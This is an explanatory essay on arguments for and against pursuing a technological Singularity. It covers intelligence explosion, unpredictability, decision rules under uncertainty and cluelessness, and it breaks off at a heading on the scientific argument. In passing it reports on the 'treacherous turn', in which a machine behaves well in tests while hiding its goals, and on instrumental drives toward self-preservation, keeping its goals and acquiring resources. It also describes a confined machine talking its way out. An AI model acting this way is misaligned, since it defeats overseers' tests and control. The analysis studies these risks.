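# Why pursue a technological Singularity? The arguments from science, welfare and art

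## What a Singularity is, and what it would take to justify one

A technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive technological progress, and after which change outruns human understanding or control. This intelligence might belong to a machine, a network of machines and their users, or people with technologically enhanced brains. Researchers disagree about whether such a transition is possible.

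They also disagree about whether anyone should want one. Some writers think people have good reason to bring a Singularity about, because it would advance knowledge, lengthen and improve lives, or create things of great beauty. Others expect it to cause human extinction. Still others think it will come regardless, and that people can choose only how it happens. They disagree partly because people have used the word for several ideas, some of which could be true even if others are false.

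### From von Neumann to Chalmers

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) later made a superhuman mind central to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

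Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than its makers could. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good's article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A few years before, Good (1962) had already named one of the rewards, "an explosive development in science", which would begin once a machine understood its own construction and could design its successor.

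The name came later, when Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, published a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists it as his first attempt at the subject in print. He wrote that once humans create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces today's warnings of human extinction back to this passage.

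Ten years later, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He listed four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. To explain how fast change would then be, he compared humans with animals. Animals solve problems at about the pace of natural selection, while humans can work through "what if" cases in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to do this faster still would be as far from us as we are from the animals. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before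 2005 or after 2030.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned this material into an argument with premises that one can deny. He used three terms: AI for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human, AI+ for artificial intelligence beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

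1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the field. Chalmers supports premise 1 partly through brain emulation, arguing that if the brain is a machine and people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, they will be able to build AI. Good's reasoning supports premise 3. Every line of the argument is also qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop. The argument also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity comparable between systems, and Chalmers concedes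 that someone might reject this.

Chalmers separates growth in intelligence from growth in speed. Suppose machines do the design work, and every two years of work, as the machines experience time, produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. The generations then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on by the calendar, which adds up to 4 years. After *n* generations the machines are 2ⁿ times as fast and 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent, and 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years have passed. Ten generations would fit into slightly less than four years, with speed up about a thousandfold and intelligence up only 2.6 times. If speed stayed constant, the same ten generations would take twenty years. The laws of physics would stop the series well before infinity, as he says, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit.

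Speed alone might not achieve much. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of thought, and he reserved the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

### Three ideas under one word

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted uses of the word "Singularity" into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

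Yudkowsky associates the accelerating-change school with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new inventions will arrive. Vinge's event-horizon school holds that minds above the human level would make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody could predict that future at all without being equally intelligent. The intelligence-explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, holds that better minds build better minds. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a nuclear chain reaction.

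The core claims support one another, but the strong claims, as Yudkowsky observed, tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman machines, predicts what the event-horizon school calls unpredictable and assumes a pace that the intelligence-explosion school expects not to hold.

People who want a Singularity may want different things: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, or a limit to prediction. A patient who hopes for better medicines each decade has a reason to want accelerating change, which could happen without superhuman minds. A physicist who wants an answer to a question beyond human ability has a reason to want an intelligence explosion, but not the limit to prediction that comes with it, and would presumably prefer that people could follow every step. An artist drawn to the wholly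 unforeseeable may want that limit and care little how fast processors improve. A writer who shows that faster progress would be good therefore still has to show that a Singularity would be.

The case for a Singularity also depends on the route to it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) found that all careful accounts share three features (superintelligence, acceleration and a discontinuity in history) but describe two different scenarios. In one, superintelligent software appears, and writers mostly describe a threat to human existence. In the other, people merge with their technology and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden concluded that "Singularity" stands for opposite things, and that this had confused the whole debate. The contrast is probably too neat. Vinge had hoped that improving humans would be the clearly safer path, but reported that he could not show it,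 because enhanced individuals might form a sinister elite, and a mind built from nothing might be gentler than one descended from millions of years of deadly competition.

A Singularity is the transition to a world that superhuman intelligence drives and humans no longer understand or control. An intelligence explosion is one process that might cause this transition.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

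Some heads of AI companies think that the process has begun. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* quotes Elon Musk, who in February 2025 placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who declared that June that "the takeoff has started". The companies' own reports are more modest. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, put the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. None of this is a self-sustaining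 loop. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Epoch AI (September 2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best models' scores on its capabilities index have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The pace increased in 2024 and has stayed roughly level since, whereas in a runaway process it should keep increasing. The scale of such an index is partly a matter of convention, so the steady pace is only limited evidence that no runaway process is under way.

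In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the growth assumptions behind the Singularity, arguing that good ideas become harder to find. For example, between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in chipmaking fell eighteen-fold, and chipmakers kept hardware capacity doubling regularly only by using more labour and capital. He concludes that advocates have yet to show why intelligence should keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, when many other quantities have grown fast for a while and then levelled off.

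### Wanting it, allowing it, expecting it

A person can believe that a Singularity is possible without wanting one. In 1991 Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus and belonged to the Extropians (a circle of technological optimists), coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believes in the concept, but the word soon came to mean someone who works to bring a Singularity about. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) describes a Singularitarian as someone who believes that the Singularity is possible, that it is a natural event and not a mystical one, that it would benefit the world, and that people should work towards it. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to hasten the Singularity and soon afterwards to make it safe. Kurzweil's definition is much weaker and requires no action. For him a Singularitarian is someone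 who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

Critics have often called the movement a religion. The science journalist John Horgan did so in 2008, and argued that engineers should work on poverty and disease instead of dreaming of transcendence. The comparison to religion may fairly describe some people's motives, but it doesn't refute their arguments, because a belief can be true even if someone holds it for comfort.

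Bringing about a Singularity, permitting one, and accepting one as unavoidable require different justifications. Bringing one about means acting to make it happen, or happen sooner. A laboratory that does this needs to show that the result would be good enough to justify the danger, and arguably also that it is entitled to impose that danger on everyone else. Permitting one means leaving others free to cause it despite being able to stop them. A government might do this without any enthusiasm for the outcome, because it judges that prevention would cost too much or require intolerable powers. Accepting one as unavoidable means believing that nobody can stop it and planning accordingly. This belief is a claim about how the world works, and someone can hold it without thinking a Singularity would be good in any respect.

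Vinge mostly took this last view. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) points out that his 1983 piece was the first published claim that the Singularity was bound to come. His 1993 essay added a reason drawn from human nature. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a country that forbids the research ensures that someone else gets there first. He wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. He also thought that humans, as the initiators, could still set the starting conditions, much as a small nudge may decide how an avalanche begins. Chalmers left more room for refusal, since he counts a decision to prevent the research among his defeaters.

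### Kinds of value

The claim that a Singularity would be good is ambiguous, because things can be good in different ways. A thing has instrumental value because of what it leads to, as a bus ticket is valuable for the journey. A thing has final value when it is worth having as an end. Most people would want an evening with an old friend even if nothing further came of it. A thing has intrinsic value when its value depends only on its own nature, not on its relation to anything else. The pleasant feeling of a warm bath is a plausible example, because whatever is good about it lies in how it feels.

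In *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated final value from intrinsic value, which many writers treat as the same. Final and instrumental value differ in whether we value a thing as an end or as a means, while intrinsic and extrinsic value differ in where the value comes from. A thing can therefore be valued as an end even though its value comes from something else. A family may treasure a grandmother's ring for its own sake and refuse to exchange it for a perfect copy, although its value to them depends entirely on who wore it. Korsgaard's own examples include a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which a cook may prize as an end, but only if it is also useful for frying.

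Someone who wants a Singularity for the cures it would bring values it instrumentally, and another source of the same cures would do as well. Someone who thinks it magnificent for a species to have created minds greater than its own is claiming that the Singularity has final value. That magnificence would depend on who created the minds and what came before, so the value would not be intrinsic. Proving that the Singularity has no intrinsic value would therefore not refute this second view.

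### The common form of the arguments

The arguments for a Singularity come from different authors with different ends in view, and none of them wrote to a common plan. Most of the arguments nevertheless fit one pattern. It is a reconstruction:

1. A Singularity would produce X, or would itself be X.
2. X is good.
3. The good of X outweighs the risks and losses.
4. No safer route gives as much of X.

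If all four premises hold, there is a reason to bring a Singularity about.

The arguments from science, welfare and art differ in the good they hope a Singularity would bring. For science it is knowledge, above all knowledge that unaided humans could not reach; for welfare, longer, healthier and happier life; and for art, beauty, novelty or the act of creation. Chalmers names goods of the first two kinds when he says an intelligence explosion might bring a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty and extraordinary scientific advances. The founding texts give art less attention, though Vinge proposed that people and machines should merge their artistic competence, in a closer collaboration than a labour-saving tool would offer.

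Premise 2 is seldom the weak point, since few people are against knowledge or health. Premise 3 must hold despite the dangers Chalmers lists, which include the end of the human race, an arms race of warring machines and the power to destroy the planet. Premise 4 receives the least discussion, though it matters a good deal. The alternative to a Singularity need not be the world as it is now. Vinge himself described a future in which machines become very powerful but never wake up, and he thought people would probably see it as a golden age, although progress would end there. The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman devices, or bind them by rules, and safely use their output after examining it. Vinge replied that a confined machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out, and that devices under strict rules would be less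 capable, so competitors would build unrestricted ones. If Drexler was right, most of the scientific and medical benefits are available without the loss of control, and premise 4 fails for them. But if Vinge's objections hold, this safer route is open only as long as everyone keeps to it.

A little arithmetic shows how premises 3 and 4 work together. Let the value of carrying on as now be zero. Let *G* be the gain if a Singularity goes well, *L* the loss if it goes badly, *p* the probability that it goes well, and *A* the value of the best safer alternative. On a simple reckoning of expected value, a Singularity is the better choice only if

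*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *A*, that is, if *p* > (*A* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*).

When the possible loss is as large as the possible gain and there is no worthwhile alternative, *p* must exceed one half. When a safer route would deliver half of the gain, *p* must exceed three quarters. If the loss would also be ten times the gain, which is a reasonable view of extinction, *p* must exceed 95 per cent. The formula leaves out a great deal, including who gains and who loses. Any figure for *p* is also a judgement about a world that, according to Vinge, no present model can describe.

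## What can be foreseen, and how to choose without foresight

People need some idea of what would follow a Singularity to judge whether it would be good, but Vinge doubted that they could have one. In 1993 he described the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded", and reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". These writers had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future.

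Forecasts of economies, wars and fashions rely on a model of what people want, what they can work out and how long they take to do it. If minds more intelligent than people begin to make the important decisions, that model would no longer describe the ones making them. To correct it, a forecaster would have to know what those minds would think of, which a less intelligent mind would struggle to do.

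### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge noticed that most sceptics he had met doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, whereas Hanson's commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

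The philosopher Nick Bostrom made one of the fullest replies to Vinge in *Singularity and Predictability*, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later quoted at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). Bostrom pointed out that Vinge's claim was strong because it meant that people know little about the world after a Singularity and cannot find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make a Singularity go well, because they could not tell which present actions would help.

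Bostrom thought that some things were predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and if several independent agents competed, economics would describe part of their behaviour. He also offered an argument about values, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or turn into them, so people can influence what those minds value.
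2. Advanced technology will give those minds great power to make the world fit their values.
3. So a person who knows the values knows roughly where the world will end up.
4. Only a few values are plausible candidates, namely those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold at the time.

Each candidate value defines what Bostrom called an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. These attractors give a forecaster a short list of hypotheses, but they leave much unknown. If the ruling value were pleasure, for instance, people might not be able to calculate which arrangement of matter would contain the most of it, or to imagine how that much pleasure would feel.

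The argument's first step is the weak one. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but only if its makers made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are easy to make, the list of candidate values is no longer short, and a survey of influential people would be a poor guide to them. The argument is therefore most convincing to someone who already expects the makers to succeed.

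The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that to predict something is to give some outcomes a higher probability than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, people could predict that Bill Clinton was very likely, but not certain, to beat Bob Dole. By that standard, people can predict a good deal about the world after a Singularity, if only by ruling things out. Relativity makes it very unlikely that anyone, however clever, will send signals faster than light. People can also learn more about such limits without new physics. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. Vinge agreed that Nielsen had identified clear goals that would remain out of reach.

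Vinge argued that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish seem to lack abstract thought, whereas people have it and so could grasp a higher mind at least in outline, if slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had even come to find it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition from the levels below it.

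In the mailing-list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney questioned a similar comparison, between people and insects. Butterflies do not understand human society, but they avoid people as they would any large animal, and that often serves them well. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. Insects can therefore cope with the few aspects of human behaviour that matter to them, and Finney thought people might do the same with superhuman minds. This is limited comfort, because people also exterminate insects by methods that the insects do not foresee.

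During the discussion, Vinge defended a more modest claim in *Singularity*, a message to the list (Vinge, 1998). He argued that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He added that this left entirely open what the later world would be like. Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes.

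The modest claim is much easier to believe than the claim that we can foresee nothing past a Singularity, but less follows from it. If the future is only harder to understand than usual, people who want or fear a Singularity still have to explain why they expect it to be good or bad.

### Is an unpredictable future anything new?

Some years later, the computer scientist Nick Szabo objected more bluntly that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market is a perpetual singularity, and so are most aspects of the weather. Large changes in how people live have surprised them before. Szabo asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read.

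Vinge (1998) had already answered a similar point in a second message headed *Singularity*. He wrote that people had adjusted to earlier technological horizons because the human mind is flexible, but that the coming change would very likely be greater, on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He agreed that a person who became more than human would see the change as a horizon rather than a singularity.

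Szabo is right that people live with unpredictability all the time, but in his examples they know from experience roughly what range of outcomes to expect. Nobody knows next year's share prices or the weather on a given day next June, but investors have a long record of average returns and of how bad crashes get, and the temperature will probably stay within a familiar range. No such record exists for the arrival of minds greater than human, and the outcomes people discuss range from extinction to a universe that Vinge imagined "filled with benevolent gods". Uncertainty over so wide a range might be a reason to avoid a Singularity, even though ordinary uncertainty is not.

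### Knowing who will win

A novice who watches a grandmaster play a club player cannot say what the grandmaster will do next, but can say who will probably win. The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on this. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

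A lead of 400 points gives 10/11, or about 0.91. The formula works without any information about moves, because a vast number of different games end with the stronger player winning, and the forecaster does not have to know which of them will occur.

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. Someone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. He finds the same pattern in existing systems. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict that it would try to win, but not which move it would make on each turn.

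The proof shows that nobody can foresee every decision of a superintelligence, but people might still foresee many of them, just as a novice can often tell that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts this. He defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and says that forecasters may still do better than chance. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes are predictable on a larger scale even though nobody can calculate their details without running through every step.

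But chess is an easy case, because it has fixed rules and one known goal, and an attack on the king harms nothing outside the game. In the wider world, knowing that a machine will reach its goal helps people predict their own fate only if the goal includes them. Yampolskiy stresses that there are infinitely many routes to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have bad side effects. A machine might also use options that nobody had imagined, just as people in the twentieth century used many that people in the tenth could not have imagined. He concludes that perfectly safe AI will always be impossible, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

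### What almost any goal requires

A forecaster knows what a chess player wants but may not know what a superintelligence wants, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) nevertheless describes three ways to predict what such a mind would do. If its designers can give it a stable goal, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If engineers copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, although copying and later enhancement could corrupt them. If people know nothing about its goals, they can still ask what would be useful for almost any goal.

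Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns this last method. Some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal for the next century can usually do more to achieve it by staying in existence, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Agents also have a reason to keep their present goals, since a later version with different goals would work towards something else. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

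According to the legal scholar John Danaher's summary in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that acquiring resources would help a machine achieve most goals. It concludes that a machine much more powerful than people, and indifferent to them, would have a use for the materials they depend on and even for the matter in their bodies.

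Such predictions are more reliable for more intelligent agents, which are more likely to recognise what would serve their goals. But the predictions have limits. A superintelligence might find it easier to trade with people than to rob them, or might have human welfare among its goals. An agent that cares only about the present moment has little reason to preserve itself. The thesis still supports the important conditional forecast that a very powerful mind whose open-ended goals leave people out is likely to be dangerous to them, whatever its plans.

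### Predictable in detail, predictable in value

A future is predictable in detail if people can foresee its particular events, and predictable in value if they can judge in advance whether it will be good or bad on balance. A student's future at a good university can be predictable in value without being predictable in detail. The student cannot foresee which friends, ideas or disappointments the next three years will bring, but may have good reason to expect to be better off for having gone.

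Someone could also foresee an outcome without knowing whether it would be good. Suppose they knew that a superintelligence would turn a whole galaxy into matter that feels intense pleasure and does nothing else. They could know every physical fact about this and still not know whether it would be a triumph or a waste.

To argue that a Singularity would have good results, we need to be able to predict the value of those results, but not their details. A patient, for example, can value a cure without knowing which molecule it uses. Vinge's wall is therefore an objection to such an argument only if it hides the value of the results as well as the details. In that case, nobody can justify or condemn a Singularity by its results.

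Most people are somewhere in between. They have reasons for hope and reasons for fear but cannot turn them into one exact probability.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose that a good outcome is worth +100 and a bad one −100, and that going without a Singularity is worth 0. Someone has studied the evidence and can say only that the probability *p* of a good outcome lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The expected value of pursuing a Singularity is

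100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100,

which runs from −40 at the lower end to +60 at the upper. Since the range includes zero, expected value alone does not decide the matter, and the person needs a further rule.

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst case is best. The midpoint rule uses the middle of the range, here a probability of 0.55, and an optimist's rule uses the top of the range.

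| Rule | Value of pursuing | Value of abstaining | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | −40 | 0 | Abstain |
| Midpoint | +10 | 0 | Pursue |
| Optimist's rule | +60 | 0 | Pursue |

Maximin also favours abstaining if it is applied to outcomes instead of expected values, since −100 is worse than 0. Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available choice. The regret is 40 for pursuing a Singularity when *p* is really 0.3 and 60 for abstaining when *p* is really 0.8, so this rule favours pursuit.

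The rules use the same evidence but disagree because they weight the two ends of the range differently. If a person gives the top a weight of *w* and the bottom a weight of 1 − *w*, the value of pursuit is 60*w* − 40(1 − *w*), or 100*w* − 40, which is positive when *w* is above 0.4. A fairly small difference in temperament, between a weight of 0.35 and one of 0.45, reverses the decision.

None of the rules is safe to follow without thinking. If the range were 0.49 to 0.99, someone following maximin would still abstain, because the expected value at the bottom is −2, even though the value at the top is +98. If the range were 0.01 to 0.51, someone following the optimist's rule would go ahead for a best case of +2. The midpoint depends on how the person measures chance, so it is less neutral than it looks. In the original example, the odds of a good outcome run from 3:7 to 4:1. The midpoint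 of those odds is about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 0.69, which gives an expected value of about +38, almost four times the earlier figure.

The stakes often matter more than the choice of rule. If the loss is ten times the gain, the expected value ranges from −670 to −120, and every rule in the table leads to abstaining. With the original stakes and a safer alternative worth +20, the midpoint rule would no longer lead to pursuit, but the optimist's rule still would.

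### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think people are in a worse position than this even in daily life. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* outline his argument. An act is identity-affecting if it changes which people will exist. Such acts probably have enormous effects that nobody can trace, because the people who come to exist will act in turn, and so will their descendants. Many important acts are identity-affecting, and many trivial acts help cause identity-affecting ones. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total. Lenman concluded that people cannot use consequences to decide what to do.

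In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrates this with someone who helps an old lady across the road. Both then reach every later point on their way home at a slightly different time, which delays or hurries the people they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of the helpful act.

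Greaves argues that the effects of an act do not fade with time like ripples on a pond, because the number of affected people grows from one generation to the next. Greaves also rejects the claim that good and bad effects cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, their sum follows a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects the average distance is about 80, so a single good deed worth 1 would usually be very small compared with the rest.

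Her own answer is to ask which act has the higher *expected* value. Suppose that helping the old lady does 1 unit of good but might also lead to a conqueror's birth. Refusing to help might lead to one too, and nobody has any reason to think either more likely. A person should therefore give the two possibilities the same probability, so they cancel out in the comparison. Only the 1 unit remains, so helping is the better choice. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, likewise argues that the paper does not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value, and adds that invisible consequences would matter even if nobody could track them.

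This answer relies on a principle of indifference, under which a person who has no more evidence for one possibility than for another should consider them equally likely. Lenman rejected the principle, and in its unrestricted form it does lead to contradictions. Greaves gives the example of a book about to be taken from a shelf. The chance that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/*n* if they are the *n* colours it might have. She argues that indifference is nevertheless reasonable in cases like the old lady's, where each possible effect has a mirror image.

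Greaves grants that other cases are harder. In what she calls complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to expect better effects from one act, other reasons to expect better effects from the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. The principle of indifference does not help in these cases. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and thinks cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves allows.

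A Singularity looks like a complex case. Greater intelligence could be expected to speed up medicine, but instrumental convergence is a reason to expect that it would threaten people. These considerations are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) gives a more hopeful reply to Lenman, arguing on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act. This argument helps a doctor or a charity that acts many times, but is much less useful for an event that may happen only once. One person could compare a Singularity to past technologies, which have mostly benefited people, while another could compare it to the arrival of a more powerful species. They would disagree mostly about which comparison to use.

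### Choosing what one will become

Even a person who knew what would happen might not know how much they would like it. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, as a first taste of durian does. It is personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Having a child is often both. Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they value, and the person deciding does not know what vampire life is like.

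In ordinary decision theory, people assign a value to each outcome and weigh it by its probability. Paul argues that people cannot assign the value in such cases, at least if it depends on what the experience would be like for them. She suggests they can instead choose on the basis of revelation, by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

Parts of this apply to a whole species. If people merged with machines, their experience and preferences might both change greatly, and it is unclear whether to judge the change by the old preferences or the new ones. A would-be parent can at least talk to parents, but humanity has no earlier species to consult. Minds that had already changed might approve only because the change had altered their standards.

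But the value of an experience to the person who has it is only part of what matters. Paul allows that people can know, without trying it, that they would hate to be eaten by sharks. They can likewise know that a plague which kills everyone would be terrible and that a cure for childhood cancer would be welcome. The problem she raises affects strange and possibly wonderful ways of living far more than it affects extinction or disease.

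Someone who chooses parenthood out of curiosity about who they will become takes much of the risk themselves, though the child has no say. A laboratory that caused a Singularity for the same reason would choose for billions of people, many of whom might prefer not to find out, and no one would have the revelation if everyone died.

### Reasons beyond human understanding

Danaher finds a similar problem in arguments for AI doom, which he compares to a debate about God. According to the problem of evil, a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and that this is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reject the inference because God may have reasons that limited human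 minds cannot see.

Danaher argues that Bostrom blocks a similar inference about AI. Critics of the doom argument have suggested that engineers could repeatedly test a confined machine and release it if it behaved well. Bostrom replies with the "treacherous turn". A machine with unfriendly goals would have a reason to behave well until it was too powerful for anyone to stop, so good behaviour in the tests would not show that it was friendly. Danaher admits that Bostrom may not mean to dismiss all such evidence, but thinks his treatment of the problem suggests a sweeping doubt about it.

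Sceptical theism has awkward consequences, since a bystander who believes that any suffering might serve a hidden good may wonder whether to prevent it. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn might have equally serious consequences, which could either reduce the doom argument to absurdity or provide an additional reason to accept it. If no test could ever show that a machine was safe, people would have a strong reason never to build one. But an argument that relies on a standard no evidence could meet also looks faulty. Danaher wants to strengthen the case for AI risk, and he asks for clearer standards for what counts as possible or probable for a superintelligence.

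The comparison is imperfect because a sceptical theist needs only the possibility of an unknown reason, while Bostrom describes a specific one, which follows from instrumental convergence. A machine that reveals unfriendly goals too early will probably fail to achieve them, so it has a reason to hide them. How far this should weaken the evidence from tests depends on how well the machine can plan and deceive, which people can investigate.

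Danaher's warning also applies to optimists who say that a Singularity will bring goods too great for humans to imagine. If people know too little to rule out such goods, they can't rule out unimaginable evils either.

### What total ignorance supports

Suppose nothing can be foreseen, so the probability of a good outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. With the earlier values, the expected value of pursuit runs from −100 to +100. As before, a person using maximin would abstain, and one using the optimist's rule would pursue. The midpoint is now 0, the same as for abstaining, and the greatest possible regret is 100 for either option. The two rules that treat gains and losses alike therefore favor neither option.

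Even maximin supports abstaining only if people know how abstaining would turn out. In the 1998 discussion, the science-fiction author David Brin described three possible futures: a singularity of some kind, self-destruction, and a retreat into a more traditional society. Vinge found self-destruction quite plausible, given the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If a world without a Singularity could also end at −100, both options have the same worst case, so maximin also gives no reason to prefer one.

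The principle of indifference, which gives each possibility equal probability, is not a reliable way to break the tie, because the result depends on how finely the outcomes are described. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a bad one −100. If the possibilities are "good" and "bad", each has a probability of one half and the expected value of pursuit is 0. If they are "people flourish", "people die out" and "people live in subjection", each has a probability of one third and the expected value is about −33, even though the person has learned nothing new.

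So if nobody can know anything about the outcome of a Singularity, there is no more reason to hurry towards it than to stay away. Yet the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, observes that the mere prospect of a Singularity changes behaviour. Once people regard the future a few decades off as unknowable, they begin to see haste as a virtue.

A cautious person might still prefer to wait, because a Singularity may be impossible to undo, while waiting keeps the choice open and allows time to learn more before deciding. This is a good argument, but it assumes some knowledge of the future, namely that people can learn something useful while they wait and that nobody else will act first. Vinge would have denied the second assumption, because he expected any country that held back to lose the race to another.

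## The scientific argument: knowledge as a reason

The scientific argument for a Singularity contains three claims, and a person can accept any of them without the others. The first is that superintelligence would speed up discovery, so useful inventions would arrive sooner. The second is that knowledge is worth having even if nobody ever uses it. The third is that a Singularity would itself be an experiment, whose result people can learn only by carrying it out. An engineer who wants better batteries needs only the first claim, while a cosmologist may want to know how the universe began whether or not the answer is useful.

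### A century of progress in ten years

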